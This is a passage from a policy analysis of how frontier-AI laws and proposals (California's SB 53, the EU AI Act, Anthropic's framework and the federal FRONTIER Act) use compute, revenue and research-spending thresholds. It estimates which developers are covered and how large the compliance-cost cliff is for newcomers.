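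Penalties would increase with global annual revenue. This suits a company covered because of its sales, but not one covered because of its research spending. A fine of 3% of Birch's revenue, for example, would be only $600,000. SB 1047 tied its maximum penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train a model, which would have worked better for a laboratory without customers. A federal law could base penalties on revenue or research spending, whichever is larger.

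The scope provisions leave the law's drafters to decide which year's figures count and how to treat affiliates. Without a rule on affiliates, Birch could divide its research between two subsidiaries. Anthropic's proposal adjusts the revenue threshold for inflation but not the spending threshold. At 3% inflation, the revenue threshold would reach about $670 million after ten years while the spending threshold stayed at $1 billion, so the spending test would cover smaller budgets in real terms. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year, which could correct this. Anthropic also suggested that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually make sense if dangerous models came to need less compute.

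### AI-derived revenue and gross revenue

SB 53 counts all revenue of a company and its affiliates. Anthropic's test counts only revenue derived from AI, which makes a large difference to a company entering AI from another industry. Suppose a retailer with $20 billion in sales trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It spends $300 million a year on AI research and earns $30 million from selling access to the model. California would treat it as a large frontier developer. Under Anthropic's test, it would have no duties until its AI business grew.

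This is probably the better rule for competition, because a big newcomer can try to challenge the leaders without immediately taking on their duties. But cost is a weak reason to exempt it. A $25 million cost that would take more than half of a small startup's revenue is about 0.1% of the retailer's, and the retailer's model is as capable as one from a specialist laboratory.

AI-derived revenue is also harder to measure. A software company might collect $4 billion in subscriptions and add an AI assistant to every plan without raising the price. Depending on how broadly the law defines AI-derived revenue, either all or none of that money would count. A laboratory that sells only AI cannot claim that its revenue comes from something else, so the ambiguity favours established companies with mixed businesses. The spending test limits this advantage, because the largest of these companies spend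 well over $1 billion on AI research and would be covered anyway.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The leading bill in Congress also includes a research-spending test. Its forerunner was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The Institute for Law & AI said the draft took months of intense negotiation. Obernolte had long wanted a Democratic partner for a bill that would override state AI laws, and Trahan wrote that the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support one.

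Obernolte and Trahan released their draft to invite comments, in the same week as a White House executive order on advanced AI and OpenAI's own federal blueprint. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) dates the blueprint to 2 June, one day after the order. The draft led to a formal bill within two months.

Obernolte introduced that bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Trahan and Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that its requirements vary with the size of the developer and include model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. Franklin said the bill ties coverage to substantial investment in AI research and development and would affect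 only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models".

Whether he is right depends on the dollar figures. Ripon Advance doesn't say how much research spending would bring a company under the bill or where the boundaries between tiers fall. A $1 billion minimum would exempt nearly every startup, while a $50 million minimum would include many companies that train their own models. Tiers can also phase in requirements as a developer grows. For example, a developer could have to publish model cards at one size and pay for audits only at a larger one, whereas Anthropic's test would impose every requirement at once.

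The FRONTIER Act would preempt state frontier rules, replacing those in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). An entrant would then have one set of thresholds and one regulator. But a developer above 10^26 FLOP that spent too little on research to be covered would lose even the light duties it has now, unless the lowest federal tier included it.

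Congress has not passed the bill. In October it was still the main AI safety bill before Congress, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 defines as catastrophic.

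The next day, David Sacks objected that the draft's 10^25 FLOP threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. In the post, reproduced by 24/7 Wall St., he allowed that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to "true frontier companies". On 30 November he argued that smaller developers would bear costs that better-funded laboratories could absorb more easily, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Leading models now take roughly 10^27 FLOP to train, about a hundred times the threshold.

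Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP no longer marks the frontier, but his conclusion about startups follows only if the compute threshold alone determines who is covered. In that case, a company could come under the bill by spending about $14 million on computing at $2 per chip-hour, or $3.5 million if the price fell to 50 cents. Under the June framework's financial conditions, the same company would be covered only if it also had more than $500 million in AI-derived revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending. Most Silicon Valley companies have neither, and cheaper computing would not change that.

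Anthropic's statements suggest, but do not prove, that the draft kept those conditions. A spokesperson said that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework". *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a response in which Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, called the bill a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. Two months before the leak, as Kahn reported, Amodei had cited exemptions based on revenue and spending as evidence that the rules Anthropic supports favour smaller competitors. It would have been odd for the company to drop conditions that its chief executive was using to defend it.

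But the draft departed from the framework in other respects. In June, Anthropic had proposed that governments publish standards for evaluators and explore licensing them. Hashim found that under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. The framework had also said that Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules matched or exceeded the strongest measures the framework proposed. The revenue and spending tests may also have changed, so confirming what happened to them requires checking the draft's definition of a covered developer rather than relying on a general assurance that the bill represents the framework.

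Cimino sorted the criticism into four topics: preemption, model blocking, risk thresholds and updates. He used "risk thresholds" to mean the amounts of harm that would justify blocking a model, not the compute figure that Sacks had attacked. Anthropic promised to rewrite the preemption language to make clear that states would keep a role in areas such as evaluator standards and a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. Cimino said it was probably time to reconsider the harm thresholds.

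Most of the pressure for these changes came from people who thought the draft too weak. Mowshowitz argued that frontier AI can cause irreversible harm, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned, in a comment quoted by Hashim, that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least burdensome audits. That competition would lower costs for a company that had just crossed the threshold, but it would also make the audits less useful. Licensing evaluators would improve the audits but would probably raise prices while qualified evaluators are scarce, hurting newly covered firms most.

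Raising the compute threshold to 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP would address Sacks's complaint that the current one is too far below the frontier. But if the financial conditions are in the bill, the change would mainly relieve companies that train mid-sized models and already earn more than $500 million a year from AI. A startup with $20 million in revenue and a $100 million research budget would be exempt at any of the three thresholds.

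## Checking which entrants are spared

Legislators and companies have proposed several thresholds that classify developers differently, and outsiders lack the figures to classify some of the most likely challengers. The four most important thresholds are the EU's 10^25 FLOP, the lower and upper tiers of SB 53, and Anthropic's proposed test, which combines 10^25 FLOP with a condition on revenue or research spending.

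Most public figures for training compute come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. If a developer publishes a model's size and amount of training data, Epoch calculates the compute from those. Otherwise it often infers the compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An inferred figure of 2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore doesn't settle whether a model crossed the EU's threshold of 10^25.

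### Has any model passed 10^26 FLOP?

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* wrongly states that no current model meets SB 53's compute threshold, and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is one of its more precise estimates. xAI's next model, Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26, the largest training run that Epoch knows of. Epoch's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, is also above the threshold, but Epoch calls it speculative and thinks the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25.

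Brookings also estimates that five to eight companies fall under the law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The two statements cannot both be true, since a company has to train, or start training, a model above 10^26 FLOP before its revenue matters. The count may be about right today, but the examples omit xAI, the company most clearly above that threshold in Epoch's data.

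Evidence for newer models is thin, because Epoch AI lists no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Meta's Muse Spark. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, is 6.6 × 10^25. Epoch also finds the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and one year at that rate would take OpenAI past 3 × 10^26. The leading developers have therefore very likely crossed the threshold, but this is an inference from a trend.

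xAI was founded only in 2023, yet it seems to have crossed first. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, evaluators did not judge Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and some people suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in training methods. If Epoch's estimates are right, Grok 4 took more than seven times the compute of GPT-5. A 10^26 threshold in the summer of 2025 would then have caught the newcomer and missed OpenAI. xAI could easily afford the duties, but a less wealthy newcomer with inefficient methods would have the same problem.

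### Fourteen developers against four thresholds

Revenue is easy to judge for the established leaders. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $13 billion in August 2025 and Anthropic's at $5 billion in July 2025, and Google and Meta earn far more from their other businesses. This report has no comparable figures for the challengers, so the table marks their results as unknown wherever they depend on revenue or research spending.

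"Likely" marks an inference. The table applies only the numerical tests. It leaves out the European Commission's power to designate smaller models and whether a developer does business in the relevant jurisdiction.

| Developer | Largest estimate or calculation (FLOP) | EU: 10^25 | SB 53: 10^26 | SB 53: 10^26 and $500 million | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4, 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely |
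| Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 (Claude Opus 4, 2025) | Yes | Likely | Likely | Yes |
| OpenAI | 6.6 × 10^25 (GPT-5, 2025) | Yes | Likely | Likely | Yes |
| Meta | 5.2 × 10^25 (Llama 4 Behemoth, 2025) | Yes | Likely | Likely | Yes |
| Google | 5 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 2023) | Yes | Likely | Likely | Yes |
| Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 (Mistral Large 2, 2024) | Likely | No known model | No known model | Unknown |
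| Moonshot AI | 1 to 2 × 10^25 (Kimi K3, 2026) | Likely | No known model | No known model | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | 9.4 × 10^24 (V4-Pro, 2026) | Too close to call | No known model | No known model | Unknown |
| Cohere | Unknown | No known model | No known model | No known model | Unknown |
| Thinking Machines | Unknown (Inkling, 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Reflection AI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
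| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unlikely | Unknown |
| Aramco | 1.1 × 10^25 (Metabrain, by 2025) | Likely | No known model | No known model | Unknown |
| SK Telecom | About 3 × 10^24 (A.X K2, 2026) | No | No | No | No |

The figures for DeepSeek and Moonshot come from the six-FLOP rule. Both companies' models use only some of their parameters, the active ones, for each token, and the rule counts only those. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 6 × 4.9 × 10^10 × 3.2 × 10^13 = 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. About 6% more would put the model over the EU's threshold. After pre-training, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models and combined them by distillation. The EU's guidelines exclude the compute used to train a teacher model, so it is unclear how much of this later training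 counts.

Moonshot AI's technical summary, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters for the model. The number of training tokens is less certain. Moonshot trained an earlier model on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025), and the same amount would put K3's training compute at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch's estimate for the intermediate model, K2.5, implies about 30 trillion tokens if K2.5 has as many active parameters as K2. Training K3 on that many tokens would have taken 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. K3 would need 160 trillion tokens to reach SB 53's threshold.

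### A small firm over the EU's line

Mistral is the clearest case of a challenger that the EU's threshold catches and the American ones spare. In December 2023 the Act's negotiators set the threshold above the models Mistral then had. Mistral Large came out less than three months later, and Epoch estimates its training compute at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on its reported cost and a cloud company's prices. That estimate is too rough to show that the model crossed the threshold. Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large 2 is stronger evidence, though if it is 2.2 times too high, that model also falls just below the threshold.

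At $2 per chip-hour, the computing for Mistral Large 2 would have cost about $29 million. Mistral released the model in July 2024, so it has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance with the EU AI Act. Mistral would have no duties for the model under SB 53.

Inflection AI, an American startup, was in a similar position earlier. It reported training its Inflection-2 model with 10^25 FLOP in 2023, before any of these laws applied.

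### Rich laboratories with little revenue

Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI each raised about $2 billion in 2025. Any of them could have paid for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which costs $139 million at $2 per chip-hour. Even after such a run, none would owe SB 53's full duties until its yearly revenue exceeded $500 million.

How fast an entrant spends its money determines whether it would meet the research-spending condition in Anthropic's test. A laboratory that spreads $2 billion evenly over three years spends about $670 million a year, which is below the $1 billion threshold but enough to pay for four training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

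Safe Superintelligence is the hardest case for a revenue test. Its founders announced in 2024 that their first product would be a safe superintelligence and that they would do nothing else until then. If they keep to that plan, the company would meet the $500 million revenue condition only after building the kind of system that most worries supporters of these laws.

People disagree about whether a startup could exceed the revenue threshold. Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's work with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED replied that a handful of promising startups arguably could, given how much capital a competitive model now takes. Anthropic's history supports WIRED's view, since the company was founded in 2021 and passed $1 billion in annualised revenue about four years later.

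In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Appenzeller and Perault object that SB 53 would put a company with few employees, which reached an annual revenue rate of $500 million after about 15 months, in the same category as Google. It would do so only if the company had also trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and taken in more than $500 million over a full calendar year. Appenzeller also says that the average startup in a16z's portfolio that develops a model builds on someone else's. Fast growth alone will therefore bring few of these companies into the upper tier, though one that trained its own frontier model could get there while still small in every other respect.

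### Foreign developers below the American line

DeepSeek and Moonshot fall outside SB 53 because they train with relatively little compute. This is partly because American export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on research and efficiency instead (Fortune, 2026).

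But their models are close to the frontier. Epoch finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. A 10^26 threshold therefore exempts competitors only months behind the leaders. This is good for competition, but the exempt models may soon have the abilities that prompted lawmakers to regulate the leaders. Of the four thresholds, the EU's is the only one that probably covers Kimi K3 regardless of Moonshot's finances.

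American entrants also benefit from these models. Fortune reports that the coding startup Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, and that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for Inkling. The EU counts the computing used to generate private synthetic data toward its threshold, but a startup can generate a lot of data with an open model without getting much closer to that threshold. If K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, generating a trillion tokens takes about 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the threshold.

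### Entrants from other industries

Chilson's Out of Control cites a figure of roughly 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million. Any of them would owe SB 53's full duties if it trained a frontier model, but almost none outside the technology industry appear to have done so.

Only one of the 33 models that Epoch had placed above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025 came from a company in a distant industry. That model, Metabrain from the Saudi oil company Aramco, used about a ninth of the training compute set as SB 53's threshold. Epoch may have missed others because it looked for lesser-known models on leaderboards and among popular downloads, where a model that a bank trained for its own staff would not appear.

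The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) from SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, describes a training budget of about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips, or 860,000 chip-hours. If each chip sustained 9 × 10^14 operations a second, the run took about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Even at twice that speed, it would be well under the EU's threshold. At $4 per chip-hour, it would cost about $3.4 million. A large company can evidently train a substantial model of its own and stay below all of these thresholds.

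xAI is the nearest real example of how the rule on affiliates works. It is now part of SpaceX, whose rocket and satellite revenue counts towards the $500 million. xAI would therefore be in SB 53's upper tier even if its models earned almost nothing.

Chilson argued that the law discourages companies outside AI from building frontier models at the margin, though he expects nearly all of them to license one regardless of the law. The compliance costs support his view. A $2 million cost would add 1.4% to $139 million of computing, which is unlikely to deter a retailer. A $25 million cost would add 18%, which might matter to a company that was already undecided.

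Like SB 1047 and the EU's rules, the law favours buying a model over building one. Each company that buys for this reason gives an incumbent another customer and one fewer possible competitor. Chilson predicted that if licensing became common, California would try to regulate the licensees too. That would make the two choices more equal, but only by adding a burden to licensing, the cheaper one.

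### Costs that reach exempt companies

An exempt startup can still bear compliance costs if its customers, suppliers or investors start to expect every company to take the precautions the law requires. There is little evidence so far of how often this happens.

The best-measured effect on entrants comes through their suppliers. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. A European startup that builds on these models loses time when this happens, although it has no duties of its own. But the figure was 7% in the UK, which has no equivalent of the AI Act, and the period starts long before the Act existed. The Act can therefore explain only part of the European delays.

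Whether customers and investors will press exempt startups to comply anyway is conjecture. Brookings expects safety reports and risk assessments to become normal in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions, so startups may find it worthwhile to adopt them voluntarily. It says some venture capital investors worry about the cost of such indirect expectations, while others see good governance as a sign that a company is ready to grow. It cites no contract that requires an exempt firm to comply and no estimate of the cost. A few more questions about AI safety might be inexpensive for a startup that already answers security questionnaires from large customers, but commissioning an outside evaluation to win a sale would not be.

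Appenzeller's account is closer to first-hand, because he attends startups' board meetings. He describes companies of about seven people, most with doctorates in computer science, for whom an impact report would be a major task. Their boards discuss whether to stay out of a regulated market or accept slower development. His account is useful evidence of how small companies react to rules that apply to them, but weaker evidence about rules that exempt them.

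Some proposals would explicitly pass duties on to exempt firms. In its June framework, Anthropic suggested that any third party with privileged or early access to a covered model, such as a version with weaker safeguards, should have to maintain security in proportion to the risk. A cybersecurity startup that tests software with such a version could then have to pay for extra security, however small it was. Anthropic also proposed that covered developers monitor for unauthorised distillation and share reports of it with one another. If developers interpreted that broadly, a startup that trains on a leading model's answers could lose access to several suppliers at once. Both effects are hypothetical, since the framework is a proposal and not a law.

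Higher prices are the smallest of these concerns. If a developer with $10 billion in revenue passed a $2 million compliance cost on to its customers in full, its prices would rise by 0.02%, and a startup that spends $5 million a year on the developer's models would pay an extra $1,000. If the compliance cost were $25 million, the startup would pay an extra $12,500.

### Chips, data and capital

Entrants already face much larger obstacles than any of these costs. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to show that the most expensive training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as in 2023. Developers must also pay for experiments and other work, which Epoch AI estimates use more research computing than final training runs do, even at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

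Competing across the whole market costs far more still. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate it spends $2 million in less than half an hour and $25 million in under six hours, so neither compliance cost will stop a rival that can match its spending.

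Access to chips depends heavily on a few companies. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 63% in early 2024. Several of them compete with the entrants that rent computing capacity from them. But Epoch AI thinks most AI computing probably does not go to frontier developers, so a well-funded challenger may be able to outbid other users for it. Chinese entrants have fewer options. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's largest one.

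Data seems to be a lower barrier, at least for text. Moonshot and DeepSeek gathered 15.5 trillion and 32 trillion tokens, and startups can generate more with open-weight models, as Thinking Machines did. But token counts don't measure quality, and an incumbent with hundreds of millions of users can learn from their requests in ways a new company can't.

The legal duties add little to the costs of a company trying to match the leaders' spending, but they could matter much more to one that competes through efficiency. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which would cost about $6 million at $2 per chip-hour. A $25 million compliance programme would cost about four times as much. SB 53, Anthropic's test and the EU's presumption all exempt such a model because of its low compute, but the next model in the series is already within a few percent of the EU's threshold.

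## Measuring the cliff for a firm that crosses the line

The compliance costs of $2 million and $25 million in the earlier examples were assumptions. Few people have tried to price these duties, and most who have were arguing for or against a law. Most of their estimates are below $2 million. Even a poor estimate is enough to show roughly how large the cliff is at a threshold of $500 million in revenue, but the exact cost matters much more at a low compute threshold.

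### What the duties cost

The most detailed estimate comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules than the negotiators were then considering. It estimates the cost per model of complying with the European Parliament's draft of the Act. It assumes that five extra staff on San Francisco salaries would spend four months on internal evaluations for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, and a little over five months for one trained with 10^26. It adds outside evaluators at $3,000 a day, an allowance for the chance that a model fails its first evaluation and needs another, and €360,000 for documentation and a quality management system (a company's written procedures for checking its own work). These add up to about €980,000 ($1.1 million) at 10^25 FLOP and €1.4 million ($1.5 million) at 10^26.

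These figures include only the work that the law would add. The Future Society assumed that every affected company already had a red-teaming system, which was truer of OpenAI than of a startup. A startup that had to hire two red-teamers at the salary in the estimate, about €425,000 each, would pay roughly $900,000 more a year. The final Act also requires protecting a model against theft, and the estimate leaves out that cost, which could be large.

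People have disagreed since 2021 about whether compliance costs should include work that companies already do. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) describes a dispute over an early draft of the Act. Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, included the hundreds of thousands of euros that a quality management system costs. Commission staff replied that this was "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had one. For the moat argument, the average cost matters less than the difference between firms. If incumbents already have the system and an entrant doesn't, the entrant has to pay for something its rivals bought years ago.

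The Commission's study is little help here. According to DataGuidance, it estimated the yearly compliance cost for an average AI product at about €30,000, or 17% of the investment in it. That implies an investment of about €176,000, far less than a frontier model requires.

The closest official American estimate is for a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden's executive order. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart 2025) reports that the department expected the quarterly survey to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. Divided among 15 companies, the most it expected to cover, that is 333 hours each, or about $34,000 at the $101 hourly wage that California's economists used for lawyers. Several trade groups called the estimate too low. Peko Wan, who runs a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, suggested $570,000 to $815,500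 a year per company. Federal auditors who reviewed 200 official estimates of this kind in 2018 found one that was too low by up to $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

Rinehart, a critic of New York's RAISE Act, also estimated the cost of the June 2025 draft, which still required audits. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), he asked leading chatbots to read the bill and estimate the hours of work it would require. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. He mentions no deduction for work that developers already did. At the same lawyer's wage, the first year would cost about $110,000 to $280,000, and an auditor's fee would probably be extra. The method is weak, since when Rinehart asked three chatbots about the Commerce rule, one gave an answer four times as high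 as another's. Still, even this critic's estimate of the first-year work is roughly that of one full-time employee.

None of these figures is an estimate of the cost of complying with SB 53, New York's amended law or the EU's final code of practice. A fiscal analysis of SB 53 for the California Legislature includes about $2 million a year for the state's Department of Justice, but that is an expense for the government, not for developers. Supporters have cited developers' behaviour instead of cost estimates. The RAISE Act's sponsors, Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, took the signing of the EU code by Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers as proof that such duties were workable. But these duties may still be expensive for a company with 40 employees, even if Amazon finds them workable.

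Opponents have not estimated the cost either. American Innovators Network's *Protect New York’s Tech Economy* warns that small companies are the least able to handle the paperwork. Andreessen Horowitz backs the group, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

The Future Society's estimate of $1.5 million per model is the best of these figures for a developer above 10^26 FLOP, because its assumptions are explicit and anyone can change them. A company that releases three new models a year could pay up to $4.6 million, although it would not need to rebuild its quality management system for each one.

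### The step at $500 million in revenue

Suppose, for illustration, that the upper tier's duties cost $5 million a year and a company keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of revenue. If its revenue rises from the $500 million threshold to $510 million, it earns an extra $2 million in profit but pays $5 million for the duties, leaving it $3 million worse off. It comes out ahead only if its revenue exceeds $525 million, where the extra profit equals the cost.

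In general, if the duties cost C a year and the margin on extra revenue is m, crossing a revenue threshold T raises profit only once revenue exceeds T + C/m. A company whose revenue doubles every year gets from T to that point in log₂(1 + C/(mT)) years. With the numbers above, that is log₂(1.05) = 0.07 years, or 26 days. A company growing by 5% a year takes a year.

| Yearly cost | Basis | Crossing pays only above | Time to get there, doubling yearly | Time to get there, growing 5% a year |
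|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.28 million | Rinehart's highest first-year figure, at a lawyer's wage | $501.4 million | 1.5 days | 3 weeks |
| $1.5 million | The Future Society, one model a year | $507.5 million | 8 days | 16 weeks |
| $5 million | Illustrative | $525 million | 26 days | 1 year |
| $25 million | Illustrative | $625 million | 17 weeks | 4.6 years |

The margin matters as much as the cost. At a margin of 5%, a $5 million cost would make crossing the line unprofitable until revenue reached $600 million. Some AI companies lose money on extra sales, so the calculation gives no break-even point for them. They are already growing for reasons other than this year's profit.

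The three state laws use total revenue for a completed calendar year, so a fast-growing company can skip the unprofitable range from one year to the next. A company that doubles its revenue each year might go from $300 million to $600 million and never report a total between $500 million and $525 million. Its chance of reporting a total in that range is about 7%. With the $1.5 million cost, the range is narrower and the chance is about 2%. A company growing by 5% a year is almost certain to report a total between $500 million and $525 million once.

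### The step at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

A compute threshold applies to each model, so the natural comparison is with the cost of training that model. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about $14 million at 10^25 FLOP and $139 million at 10^26.

| Compliance cost | Share of a 10^25 run | Share of a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|
| The Future Society's estimates ($1.1 million and $1.5 million) | 8% | 1% |
| $3 million (illustrative) | 22% | 2% |
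| $5 million (illustrative) | 36% | 4% |

The Future Society reached much lower shares, 0.42% at 10^25 FLOP and 0.07% at 10^26, and concluded that the costs were negligible. Its shares were lower because, for each model, it divided by the full purchase price of the chips, the other hardware and a year of staff, which came to €234 million for a 10^25 model. It reasoned that developers had to buy chips because cloud companies in 2023 often had no cluster big enough to rent. But a developer that buys chips can use them for its next model too, and a startup that rents them pays only for the hours it uses.

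Measuring the step against rental cost alone makes it look too steep, because a startup also pays researchers. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) puts hardware at roughly half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a frontier model. If the same proportions hold at 10^25 FLOP, a model that needs $14 million of computing would cost $21 million to $28 million in total, and a $3 million duty would add 11% to 14%. The European Commission estimates that training a model at its threshold costs tens of millions, so the duty would add a similar or lower percentage.

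Complying with the duty takes up a small share of a frontier developer's budget. *Sovereign by necessity* cites estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading training programme in 2026 and $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. A $3 million compliance cost would be at most 0.3% of the 2027 figure. The EU's threshold therefore puts its largest proportional burden on a company that trains a single model slightly above 10^25 FLOP. That burden grows as chip prices fall, and at $1 per chip-hour, $3 million is 43% of the computing bill.

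Avoiding a compute threshold is also much cheaper than turning away customers to stay under a revenue threshold. A company that plans a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and stops at 10^25 saves the cost of the duties and $2.8 million in computing. It gives up a sixth of its training compute, but Heim and Koessler's figures suggest that it could often make up for this with improvements after training.

### Would a challenger stop growing?

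Chilson argued in Out of Control that thresholds such as SB 53's distort firms' growth and can reduce how many challengers grow big enough to compete with incumbents. He compared them with France's fifty-employee threshold. He gave no figure for compliance costs and no evidence from AI companies, so his claim about this industry depends on whether AI companies face incentives similar to those of French firms.

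A fast-growing AI company would lose a great deal by staying just under a limit, while a business content with its size could do so for years and lose little. Suppose the AI company's revenue would otherwise rise from $400 million to $800 million this year. Stopping at $500 million would save it $5 million but lose it $300 million of revenue, or $60 million of profit at a 20% margin. Stopping would not be worthwhile even if it saved $25 million. The company's investors would lose even more, because they pay for expected growth.

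Chilson's argument works better for a company that would grow from $490 million to $514.5 million. It would give up $2.9 million of profit by stopping at the threshold, and save $5 million. But SB 53 applies to such a company only if it has also trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, and at $2 per chip-hour, that training would cost more than a quarter of its yearly revenue. Few companies growing at 5% a year would spend that much on training a model. So the companies with the best reason to stay below the revenue threshold are the least likely to be frontier developers, at least until training at this scale becomes much cheaper.

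The available growth figures for AI companies support the same conclusion, but they come from the companies that succeeded. Anthropic's revenue would have grown from $500 million to $525 million in about a week at the pace Amodei reported for 2025. A challenger whose sales have stalled at $480 million could behave differently, and the leaders' growth is weak evidence of what it would do.

The cost of crossing a threshold looks too small to deter investors from backing challengers in the first place. A permanent cost of $5 million a year has a present value of $50 million at a 10% discount rate. If investors give a startup a 5% chance of ever reaching the threshold, the expected cost is $2.5 million, and less once they discount for the years before it gets there. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI each raised about 800 times that much in 2025.

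Delay could cost a company more than compliance itself. The Future Society's $1.5 million estimate counts the wages of people who spend months on evaluations, but not the sales a company loses if the model has to wait for them. If a model would bring in $200 million a year, a one-month delay costs $16.7 million in revenue and $3.3 million in profit, and the lost profit alone is more than twice the estimate. SB 53 imposes no waiting period, but a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments by the day of release. A developer that already tests its models during training may lose no time, while a newly covered company that starts testing when the model is finished could lose weeks.

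### Features that lower the step

SB 53 imposes its obligations in two steps, and the first is lighter. A developer that crosses 10^26 FLOP has to start publishing release reports and preparing for incidents, so it has some of the necessary processes in place before it reaches $500 million in annual revenue. The benefit is limited because the law still requires most of the expensive work, such as the safety framework, all at once at the second threshold. That second step would be even larger if legislators had kept the audits planned for 2030.

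The previous-year rule doesn't change the cost but delays it until the company is larger. If a company's revenue doubles every year and reaches $525 million in one year, it pays the $5 million the next year, when it takes in $1.05 billion. The cost is then 0.5% of its revenue instead of 1%. For a company growing by 5%, the share falls only to 0.9%. The rule therefore helps fast-growing companies most, although the cliff already mattered least for them.

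The FRONTIER Act, the leading federal bill, goes further, with three tiers. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the figures, which cover the preceding 36 months and include affiliates.

| Tier | Conditions | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model above 10^26 FLOP | Release reports, incident reports |
| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Safety framework, registration, yearly independent audit |
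| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

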